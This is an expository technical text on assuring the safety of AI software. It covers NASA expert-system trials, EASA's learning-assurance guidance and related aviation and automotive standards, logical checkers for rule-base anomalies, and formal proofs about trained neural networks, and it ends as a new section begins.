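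The Bus Loss Smart System watched for electrical faults on the Space Shuttle and alerted a flight controller. In most projects by the group that built it, the same flight controller was the expert, the developer and the user. The group thought inspections were too expensive, and French and colleagues wrote that it considered requirements "more of an enemy than a friend". The developers tested the system on simulations and about ten special cases, and considered the testing done if it passed them all.

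The NASA and IBM team proposed a requirements document, based on a US military standard, that divided requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover matters such as response time and output format, which developers can state as precisely as for any other program. Competency requirements cover the system's knowledge. At the waterworks, "show the advice within five seconds" would be a service requirement, and "recognize a worn bearing as reliably as an experienced fitter" would be a competency requirement. For competency requirements, the team asked for a minimum that the system must reach, which is easier to write than a full account of what the expert knows.

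Statistical testing came after the document inspections. The testers would write simulation scripts with at least one failure for each electrical bus, run the system on them, and record its hours of operation and its errors by severity. A reliability model would use this record to estimate the system's average time between failures. For instance, if the system made four serious errors in 200 hours, the simplest estimate would be one every 50 hours. A manager could certify this estimate, provided that the scripts resembled real operations.

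The other project was about prototypes for Space Station Freedom, the planned American station that later became part of the International Space Station. The team proposed to judge first whether each prototype was useful, and to write detailed requirements and test for correctness only if it was. This would have saved a lot of work on prototypes that were not useful.

Neither trial got as far as testing the finished software. When the consultants left, the Bus Loss group had draft requirements and design documents, but it apparently followed the approach less well afterwards than they had hoped. None of the station prototypes reached the assessment of correctness, mainly because the station's architecture had changed by then. French and colleagues call their results "only moderately successful at best". They think uptake was poor because their six to eight months with the projects were too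 short and because, without an enforced process, nobody had to carry on after they left. The trials do not show whether the method would have made either system more reliable.

### Keeping records of training

Taylor's NASA guidance extended configuration control to neural networks. Configuration control means recording exactly which version of every item went into a release and who changed what.

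Source code is the most important thing to record for an ordinary program, but it is not enough for a trained network. The waterworks network's code is a few lines of arithmetic that may never change. If an engineer retrains the network and accidentally leaves out last winter's pump records, the code stays the same but the alarms change. A useful record therefore also has to cover the data, the network's design, the starting weights, the step size and the order of the examples. A colleague can then rebuild the network and find out which change caused the new alarms.

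The records restore some traceability, though only from a version of the network back to the data that produced it.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced the most detailed extension of the life cycle to trained networks. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it has not seen, and be robust to disturbances and unusual conditions.

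Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V. They go down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the details of the code, and up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA turns the V into a W for machine learning because engineers go down and up twice. They first prepare data, train a model and verify it on the development computers. Then they convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. Conventional parts of the system still follow the V.

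EASA illustrates the process with a landing aid for small aircraft made by Daedalean. A camera in the nose films the ground ahead, and a neural network finds the runway and its four corners in the image. Ordinary code then works out the aircraft's position and shows the pilot how far it is from the correct glide path, but the pilot makes every decision.

#### Operational domain and data requirements

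The engineers begin with the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The landing aid is for hard-surface runways, in daylight and good visibility. The domain also specifies ranges for altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. For the network, the engineers refine this into an "operational design domain" by adding properties of the camera image, such as brightness and contrast. Experts then review the ranges and how they depend on one another.

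Nobody can write down how to recognize a runway, so engineers can partly replace that missing specification by stating where and when the network must recognize one.

The data requirements follow from the domain. EASA asks applicants to specify, among other things, the origin of the data, their accuracy and resolution, the rules for labelling them, and how completely they must cover the domain. One method that EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which cuts the domain into cells, and to count the examples in each cell. The landing aid has eight main parameters. With only five intervals for each, there are

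$$5^8 = 390{,}625$$

cells. Many of them will be impossible or unimportant, but filling the others still takes a large number of flights. EASA says that judging completeness usually requires extensive expert work, and that teams have to use several methods and decide case by case.

People label each image by marking the four corners of the runway. At Daedalean, several independent people labelled the images and checked the labels, and reviewers inspected samples of the labels under ISO 2859-1, a standard factories use to inspect batches of goods.

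The team then divides the data into training, validation and test sets. Successive frames from one landing are almost identical, so if the landing aid's images were divided at random, the network could do well on the test by memorizing its training images. Daedalean therefore took account of runways and landings when dividing the data, so that the tests would include runways the network had not seen. A separate group created the test set, and the developers had no access to it.

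#### Training and generalisation bounds

Before training, the engineers record the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the method for choosing the starting weights, and the performance they expect. They must also confirm that the system can't learn in use, because EASA does not yet accept applications that do. Daedalean's engineers trained the network several times on different subsets of the data and compared the results to check that it did not depend heavily on a few images.

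EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than it did in development. One classical bound uses the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many examples a type of model could fit whatever their labels were. For a training set of $n$ independent examples, the concept paper gives the bound as

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

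where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Take a model with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a deep network, and one million training images. With $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is about 0.83, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong 83% of the time in the air. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 would take about 3.5 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to use for large networks.

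The alternative is to calculate a bound from the test set, which makes the size of the network irrelevant. With $n$ independent test images, a standard bound on the amount by which the true error rate exceeds the measured one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, which is much more useful. However, the bound assumes that the images are independent. If they come from 50 landings and the frames within each landing are nearly identical, the team effectively has closer to 50 examples, and the bound grows to 21 percentage points. The calculation therefore requires records of which landing each image came from.

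#### Verifying the model twice

The engineers now run the trained model on the test set and compare the results with the requirements. They also check that small disturbances, such as camera noise, don't change the output too much anywhere in the domain. Robustness tests cover fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial examples. For the landing aid, Daedalean also calculated how errors in the corner positions would affect the aircraft's estimated position, since the aircraft's position is what matters to the pilot.

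If the model fails testing, the team can correct the data or change the training and try again. But the developers have now learned something from the test set and may fit the next version to it, even unintentionally. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set. Repeated failures can therefore be expensive, and a manager may be tempted to keep treating the old set as independent.

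After a successful test, the engineers freeze the weights and convert the model for the aircraft's computer. They may round the weights to save memory or use a different mathematical library, and either change may alter the model's output in a borderline case. So they identify every conversion step, assess its effect, and run the test set again on the converted model. They also test the model on the target computer with the real sensors. Graphics processors, which engineers commonly use to run networks, will need new guidance.

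#### The independent data check

EASA calls the last AI-specific step "verification of verification". After the model has passed its tests, reviewers check again whether the domain was right, whether all three data sets met their requirements, and whether the test set covered the whole domain. In the Daedalean example, they could confirm that the developers had not used the test images, because nobody had labelled them until the test phase.

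They also check that the performance tests covered every pair of parameters, which is far more practical than covering every cell. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and with five intervals per parameter, those pairs have only 700 combinations to cover. However, a test set that covers them all could still omit a combination of three conditions, such as low sun, high contrast and a steep approach.

Finally, engineers verify the requirements of the complete system in the traditional way.

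The landing aid is an illustration and falls well short of a full certification. The projects behind it did not write down the complete requirements for the system and its parts, which EASA says would be central to a real assessment. The test flights also used uncertified commercial hardware. The missing requirements are the more serious problem, because the main attraction of the life-cycle approach is that it makes people write them.

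### Rules and standards up to late 2026

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the notice as the first of two steps. The notice sets out a general framework for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and a second proposal is to apply that framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September.

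EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, the family that includes expert systems. It also extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human may be far away or absent. EASA had already noted in Issue 02 that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, which helps explain the addition of symbolic AI.

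Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first wrote a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish how and why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI. It has since been drafting a standard for developing and assuring systems with machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

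The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, slides by SAE and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, a year after EASA proposed its own guidance on the subject.

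The car industry has moved a little faster. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which Borg and colleagues found unsuitable for deep networks, by adding a life cycle for the AI component and another for its data. The component's developers must also write an assurance argument explaining why the evidence as a whole justifies calling it safe. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard.

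### How much the records prove

Critics of process evidence object that it mainly describes what the developers did, and that a careful team can still produce a bad network. Even if the landing aid's data are under version control, the reviewers have sampled the labels, and every plan is signed, the network could mistake a straight stretch of motorway for a runway.

Defenders of the life cycle reply that the engineers also test behaviour. In the W-shaped process, they test the trained model, then the converted model, and then the component in its system, all against requirements fixed in advance. This is a good reply, and Daedalean's method supports it. Its engineers took only "minimal credit" from the training environment as grounds for trusting the network, and relied mostly on tests of the finished model.

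The records are still necessary because nobody can judge the test results without them. A score of 99% means little if the developers had seen the test images, if the images came from the same landings as the training data, or if the version in the aircraft is not the one that the testers examined. Nobody can detect these problems from the score alone. The objection is right that process evidence provides little direct evidence of behaviour, but the value of the direct evidence depends heavily on the process.

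The reply is much weaker for failures that must be extremely rare. For a failure classed as hazardous on a large airliner, regulators typically allow a probability of no more than about one in ten million per flight hour. To show this by testing alone, with 99% confidence, a team would need about 46 million hours without a failure, or more than 5,000 years of continuous flight. Makers of conventional avionics can't test for that long either, so they rely on reading the code, tracing every line to a requirement and measuring structural coverage. These steps work worst on networks, and records of the data and the training only partly replace them.

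EASA seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In Issue 02 it said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at assurance levels A and B, the two strictest for equipment on aircraft, because acceptable methods did not yet exist for some of the most demanding objectives. For unsupervised learning, where the training examples have no labels, it would accept only the low level D. A network that did the landing aid's job on an airliner would normally need level B, because EASA thinks a failure of the aid could contribute to a hazardous situation. The rules for light aircraft are more lenient.

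EASA states objectives and leaves most of the choice of tools and methods to the applicant, so even at the lower levels, two teams could follow the same process and produce evidence of very different quality. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to achieve these objectives is an open question and offers its own processes as a partial answer. The choice of parameters for the operational domain is especially important because all later coverage checks depend on it. EASA admits that nobody can list every possible background for an image. If no one thinks to include motorways, the test set can cover every pair of parameters and still contain no images with motorways.

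## Checking a rule base by logic

A rule base is easier to inspect than a neural network. Every condition that affects its advice appears by name in some rule, so a program can list the combinations of those conditions and work out which conclusions follow from each one. Developers can find some faults this way before they run any test cases.

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) gives two reasons for checking rules by logic as well as testing them. Even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. Also, a team building an expert system from scratch may be unable to run even a simple case until it has written the inference engine and all the rules. A checking program needs only the rules and can start before they are all written.

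### Five rule anomalies

A rule anomaly is a suspicious pattern among rules, which may or may not be an error. The waterworks could have any of these five:

| Anomaly | First rule | Second rule | What looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | IF the bearing is worn, THEN stop the pump | IF the bearing is worn, THEN keep the pump running | The same situation leads to opposite conclusions |
| Redundancy | IF the vibration is high AND the temperature is rising, THEN the bearing is worn | IF the temperature is rising AND the vibration is high, THEN the bearing is worn | Both rules do the same job |
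| Subsumption | IF the vibration is high, THEN the bearing is worn | IF the vibration is high AND the temperature is rising, THEN the bearing is worn | The first rule already covers every case of the second |
| Circularity | IF the bearing is worn, THEN the shaft is loose | IF the shaft is loose, THEN the bearing is worn | The engine could go round in a loop |
| Missing rule | IF the pump is small, THEN send one fitter | IF the pump is large, THEN send two fitters | No rule covers a medium-sized pump |

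According to Suwa and colleagues, only conflict is certain to be an error. Redundancy does no harm in a system that stops at the first rule to succeed, unless someone later edits one copy and not the other. It matters in a system like MYCIN, which scored each conclusion by how strongly the evidence supported it. MYCIN combined two favourable scores $a$ and $b$ as $a + b(1-a)$. If a rule supports "the bearing is worn" with a score of 0.6, an accidental copy of that rule raises the score to 0.84 without any new evidence.

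Subsumption may be intentional. An expert may want a rising temperature to add weight to a conclusion that high vibration already supports, or may want the general rule as a fallback if the specific one fails. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, argue that a tool should warn about such pairs anyway, because a fallback works only if the engine tries the rules in the right order, and another engine may not. They also point out that an anomaly can be a symptom of a different fault. For example, the developer may have forgotten to give the general rule a second condition of its own.

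Many engines detect when they are entering a loop and stop, so circular rules can be useful if the user can supply one of the facts directly. An apparent gap in the rules may be a combination of conditions that never occurs. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their paper.

### The ONCOCIN rule checker

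Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised Stanford physicians on cancer patients in trials of experimental treatments. Each rule set one quantity, such as a dose, in a stated context, such as a particular drug within a particular combination. The checker grouped the rules by quantity and context and made a table for each group.

The worked example is the dose of the drug cytoxan in a combination called CVP. A developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know if this had caused any errors. The seven remaining rules used three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts allowed a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this was the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. A cycle can have any number, but the rules mentioned only 1, so the program treated each cycle condition as "1"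 or "other". Three conditions with two values each make $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations.

| Combination | Counts allow full dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, and 76 as default | No problem |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67 | Redundancy |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | 76 as default | No problem |
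| C4 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82, and 76 as default | No problem |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | 76 as default | No problem |
| C8 | No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

In C1, rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, while rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose. The two rules don't conflict, because rule 76 is a default that the engine tries only if the ordinary rules fail. A checker that ignored this would have reported false conflicts in both C1 and C5.

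The conflict in C6 is real. Both rules start from 250 milligrams or the previous dose, whichever is lower, but only rule 69 then reduces the dose because of the patient's poor blood counts. If the previous dose was 240 milligrams and the counts are low enough to require halving it, rule 600 gives 240 and rule 69 gives 120. Rule 600 is probably wrong, since it gives the same dose that rule 82 gives patients with good counts. But the program can't determine which rule is wrong, so it reports both and leaves the choice to the expert.

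The gaps in C4 and C8 also concern patients with poor counts. The default rule requires good counts, so the rules give these patients no dose. For each gap, the program can draft the missing rule in English with the dose left blank, and the expert fills in the dose or rejects the rule. Chemotherapy often lowers blood counts, so an expert would probably want to fill both gaps. The redundancy in C2 is less urgent. Rules 667 and 67 give the same dose and ONCOCIN stops at the first success, so the duplicate changes nothing for now.

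While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. It once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realized that several yes-or-no conditions would be better as values of a single condition. The specialists and the programmers also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

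The method's weakness is the size of the table. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so $n$ conditions need $2^n$ rows. Four conditions need 16 rows, ten need 1,024, and twenty need over a million. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its contexts divided the rules into small groups. Other rule bases don't divide so well. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity and would therefore share one table.

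Rules that compare numbers can also leave very narrow gaps. Rushby describes a rule base where, under one condition, a reading above 20 counted as "high", one above 6 and up to 20 as "medium", and one below 6 as "false". No rule covered a reading of exactly 6. He gave the rules to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and it failed to prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", it found the proof in a couple of seconds. Random testing could easily have missed this gap.

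### From pairs of rules to chains

TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis wrote for MYCIN in the 1970s, was the first program for debugging a rule base. When MYCIN gave a wrong diagnosis, the physician could use TEIRESIAS to trace it back to the responsible rules and correct them. TEIRESIAS also recorded which conditions usually appeared together in rules. If nearly every rule about one kind of infection mentioned the patient's age and a new one didn't, it prompted the physician to consider adding a clause about age. This only worked once there were enough rules to show a pattern. Suwa and colleagues' checker could work from the start because it used definitions of error instead of patterns in existing rules.

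*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) described CHECK, a program for an expert-system shell at the aerospace company Lockheed. CHECK added tests for circular rules and for dead ends, such as a condition that no rule or user can satisfy. The version in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) also looked for unnecessary conditions and illegal values, which catches many typing errors.

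CHECK compares the rules two at a time. For $n$ rules this takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 rules, which is easy for a computer. But some conflicts don't appear in any pair. Rushby gives an abstract example, and the same thing could happen at the waterworks:

1. IF the vibration is high, THEN the bearing is worn.
2. IF the pump is less than a year old, THEN it is under warranty.
3. IF the bearing is worn, THEN the staff should open the pump.
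4. IF the pump is under warranty, THEN the staff should not open the pump.

No two of these rules have the same conditions, so comparing them in pairs reveals no problem. But for a six-month-old pump with high vibration, the rules produce both pieces of advice.

Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, presented a method for finding such conflicts and a program, KB-Reducer, that carries it out. KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. Rules 1 and 2 are at the bottom because they depend only on findings, the facts that come from the user. Rules 3 and 4 depend on them, so they are one level up. Working upwards, the program then calculates a label for each conclusion, which lists the smallest sets of findings that lead to it. The label for "open the pump" is {high vibration}, and the label for "do not open the pump" is {less than a year old}. In general, if $L(h)$ is the label of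 a conclusion $h$, there is a potential contradiction whenever

$$E_1 \in L(h), \qquad E_2 \in L(\text{not } h), \qquad E_1 \cup E_2 \text{ is possible}.$$

Here the combined set is a young pump with high vibration. KB-Reducer reports it unless someone has declared that the combination can't occur.

The labels also reveal redundancy across chains of rules. Suppose the rules are A implies B, B implies C, and A implies C. KB-Reducer reports both rules that conclude C, because each makes the other unnecessary. The developer can safely delete either one but not both.

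Ginsberg states that the method can in principle find every potential contradiction and redundancy in rules that are no more expressive than propositional logic, in which each statement is true or false and there are no variables such as "any pump". However, it can take a lot of computing time. In the worst case, each finding can be true, false or irrelevant to a conclusion, so $n$ findings allow $3^n$ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 findings. In practice, rule writers make far fewer distinctions. Preece and colleagues report that KB-Reducer needed 35,000 sets and 10 hours of processor time to check a base of 570 rules. They considered this acceptable because the program could run unattended and, after a change, should only need to recheck the affected parts.

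The guarantee also depends on how the inference engine works. Preece and colleagues list three assumptions: a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, any rule whose conditions hold is free to fire at once, and all the findings are available before the engine draws any conclusions. The rules also can't be circular, because the program could not sort them into levels. ONCOCIN breaks the second assumption because its default rules wait for the others to fail, so KB-Reducer would presumably have reported rules 76 and 80 as a contradiction. Ginsberg maintained that the results were still useful when the assumptions held only roughly, but they were then no longer a guarantee.

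Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal built a tool called COVER that, unlike KB-Reducer, looks for missing rules. It also follows chains of rules. COVER avoids generating most of the enormous table by combining only conditions that the existing rules connect and by trying small combinations first. If it finds that no rule covers a pump without a pressure reading, it reports that and skips every larger combination that also lacks the reading. For a base of 144 rules with 49 three-valued conditions, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations, while a full table would have $3^{49}$ rows, or about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$.

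The first shortcut can make COVER miss gaps. If the developers never thought of connecting a pump's age with its vibration, no rule will mention both, and COVER may not check whether such a rule is missing. The tool is therefore better at finding gaps in a pattern the developers have already noticed than at finding a pattern they have overlooked. Preece and colleagues defend the shortcut because the alternative would overwhelm the developer with meaningless combinations, which is a persuasive argument when there are $10^{23}$ rows.

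The advice on using COVER was to run the fast tests often and the slow ones rarely. Searching for dead ends and loops takes minutes, so a developer can do it after adding a few rules. Following all the chains often takes hours and makes sense only after major changes. Repairing conflicting pairs first also helps, because one bad pair near the end of many chains will produce a separate warning for each chain.

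### Specification and proof

All these tools look for patterns that are suspicious in any rule base. They cannot show that a particular system does what its users want, or even that it avoids a particular disaster, because they have no description of either.

It was also somewhat unclear what the tools were checking for. Rushby complained in 1988 that none of the published tests defined consistency formally, and showed that the usual definition in logic was the wrong one. Suppose one rule concludes from high vibration that the bearing is worn, and another concludes from high vibration in a new pump that it is not worn. The two are logically consistent, because both can be true if new pumps never have high vibration, but they are inconsistent as rules, because a new pump that does have high vibration will trigger both.

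*Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) formally defines consistency and proposes two ways to write specifications for expert systems. The first, constraint satisfaction, suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognize. Rushby's earlier example was a program that plans how to load an aircraft so that it stays balanced even while the crew unloads it in flight. The second, model inversion, suits problems such as diagnosis, where engineers can often describe how a fault produces its symptoms, but the expert system has to work backwards from the symptoms to the fault.

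Rushby had already suggested that proving a whole expert system correct might be too much, and that developers should instead try to prove that it could not go badly wrong, an aim researchers later took up for neural networks. He illustrated this with three rules from a textbook program that packs groceries. In his example, a bag breaks at 30 pounds, large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small items weigh up to 2 pounds. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, or an equivalent mixture.

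The proof has two steps. The first shows that the program starts in a safe state, which is true because an empty bag is safe. The second must show that no rule can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The rule for large items adds them only to a bag that is empty or holds other large items, so the bag never exceeds $6 \times 4 = 24$ pounds. The rule for medium items works the same way and gives at most $12 \times 2 = 24$ pounds. But the rule for small items adds them to any bag that isn't full. A bag with 14 small items can weigh 28 pounds and still be far from full, and the next item can bring it to 30 pounds. The proof therefore fails at the rule for small items, which is the one to change.

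With six kinds of item, testing every order of up to 100 items would take about $8 \times 10^{77}$ tests. The proof takes a paragraph, but it depends on the weight limits and on the assumption that items can enter a bag only through these three rules.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, tried some of these ideas on a NASA prototype with 104 rules. It detected faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with thrusters for astronauts working outside their spacecraft. They found errors in the prototype, but they also concluded that it was not really an expert system. Seventy-three of the rules just stored the correct thruster settings, which would normally go in a table. Most of the others carried out a fixed series of tests and used about ten variables to keep track of which test came next. Rushby and Crow rewrote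 the system in BASIC, a simple conventional language.

Rushby and Crow couldn't understand the NASA rules without following the order in which the inference engine fired them. This is awkward for the logical approach, whose supporters often described rules as statements of knowledge that a reader could understand without knowing anything about the engine. Rushby and Crow suspected that other NASA "expert systems" were similar. For such systems, developers might do better to write an ordinary program and use ordinary methods on it.

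### Rules that are consistent but wrong

The checkers compare rules only with one another, so they cannot detect rules that are consistent but wrong. For example, if "worn" and "sound" were swapped in every conclusion of a correct, anomaly-free rule base about pump bearings, its advice would be wrong in every case, but the checkers would still find no conflicts, loops or gaps.

Rushby made the related objection that the checkers treat the symptoms of unreliable rule bases, not their causes. If such crude tools find problems, he asked, how many deeper ones do they miss? His evidence was an experiment by Pearce with two systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. The first had 110 handwritten rules. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. The second had 75 rules, which a program generated from a model of the power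 supply. The checker found no problems in them, the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults, and it took half as long to develop. Fourteen faults is a small sample, but the idea is good, because it is much easier for an engineer to check a model against the satellite's wiring than to check a list of rules against it.

In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues at Lockheed offered a different answer, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), which succeeded CHECK. They wanted EVA to help check whether both the expert's knowledge and the program were correct. To do this, EVA uses meta-knowledge, which here means general facts about the subject that the developers state separately from the rules.

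Some of this meta-knowledge is about what words mean. If one rule concludes that an object is a submarine and another concludes from the same facts that it is not a ship, a simple checker treats the conclusions as unrelated. EVA finds the conflict once someone has stated that every submarine is a ship. Other meta-knowledge rules out combinations of properties. In one example, new big things are expensive and broken big things are not, so a truck that is new, big and broken causes a contradiction. EVA prompts the developer to say whether such a truck is possible. If it is not, EVA stores the combination as incompatible and stops reporting the contradiction.

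EVA's designers also planned ways to find rules that are consistent but false, which comparing rules with each other cannot do. Given the rule that any man can be president of the United States, a "rule refiner" would pick men from the knowledge base and ask the developer whether each could be president. The developer answers no for a 22-year-old American and for a Frenchman, and adds conditions on age and birthplace. The refiner then tries a 37-year-old American woman. The developer answers yes, which shows that the rule was also too narrow, and changes "man" to "person".

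The same approach could catch the faulty waterworks rule that gives a worn bearing as the cause of high vibration in a newly installed pump. If a fitter states separately that a new pump can't have a worn bearing, the rule contradicts that statement. Meta-knowledge like this gives rule bases some of the useful repetition that Rushby found missing from their languages.

Someone has to write down all of this meta-knowledge, though. With 49 conditions there are 1,176 pairs that might be incompatible, and many more groups of three. Preece and colleagues note that developers often discover which combinations to exclude only after a check reports them. The meta-knowledge can also be wrong. Stachowitz and colleagues give an example in which a person's age must be between 1 and 110 and a child's between 0 and 12, so a child aged 0 would not count as a person. EVA was designed to check its constraints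 against each other to catch such errors.

It is hard to say how well EVA worked, because many of its parts were still plans when Stachowitz and colleagues described them. Preece and colleagues later complained that the papers on EVA contained only toy examples and did not always separate finished work from future work. Even a finished EVA would have relied on the same experts for both the rules and the meta-knowledge, so it could catch their slips and omissions but not their mistaken beliefs. If the fitters wrongly believe that high vibration always means a worn bearing, their constraints will agree with their rules, and they will discover the error only when they open the pumps.

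## Proving properties of trained neural networks

Once engineers freeze its weights, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function made of multiplications, additions and simple steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It has no rules for a checker to compare, and nobody can understand a hundred million weights by reading them. But a program can calculate with the weights and sometimes prove a statement about every input in a given range.

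Random testing can easily miss adversarial examples, but a proof that covers every small variation of a picture would rule them out. As with Rushby's proof about grocery bags, the aim is usually to show that the network can't do one particular bad thing.

### Lipschitz bounds

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, worked on networks that replace lookup tables in flight control. Before such a network could fly on a civilian aircraft, engineers had to show that no combination of inputs would produce an undesirable output. Hull and his co-authors used Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

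$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

Let $f$ be the difference between the network and the table it replaces, and suppose its Lipschitz constant is $L = 4$. If the engineers test the network on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, every input is within 0.005 of a tested one. The error can therefore be at most $4 \times 0.005 = 0.02$ above the largest error they measured. Knowing $L$ justifies the inference from tested inputs to nearby ones, which testers of AI software otherwise have to take on trust.

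By 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration was in the process of qualifying a software tool based on this method. But the method works best for small networks with few inputs. With five inputs and 100 grid points for each, the grid has 10 billion points. The constant is also hard to calculate for a large network, and the easy estimates are much too high.

### A network with two units

Later methods work through the network unit by unit. Take a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1:

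$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Its two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Suppose the engineers need to know that $y$ never exceeds 1.

The quickest method is to calculate interval bounds, the range of values that each quantity can take. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x_2$ is 0, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is 1. Calculating each unit's interval separately ignores their shared dependence on $x_2$.

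An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases according to which units are on:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | When this happens | Formula for $y$ | Largest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $0$ | 0 |
| On | Off | $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| Off | On | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1 |
| On | On | $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | $2x_1 - 1$ | 1 |

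So $y$ is never more than 1. The formula is linear within each case, and standard software can quickly find the maximum of a linear formula even with thousands of variables.

Verification is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Each unit can be on or off, so $n$ units can need $2^n$ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. They show how to turn any problem from a well-known family of logic problems into a question about a network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on all those logic problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

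Verifiers can skip most of the cases in practice. Suppose the verifier splits on $h_1$ first. When $h_1$ is off, $y = h_2$, which the interval bound shows is at most 1, so the verifier does not need to split on $h_2$ and three cases are enough. This strategy is called branch and bound, and it needs fewer cases when the bounds are tighter.

One way to get tighter bounds is to use straight lines instead of ranges. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

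$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = x_1 + \frac{1}{2} \le 1.5.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel because the lines keep track of where each value came from. The bound falls from 2 to 1.5 without splitting.

### Searching for a counterexample

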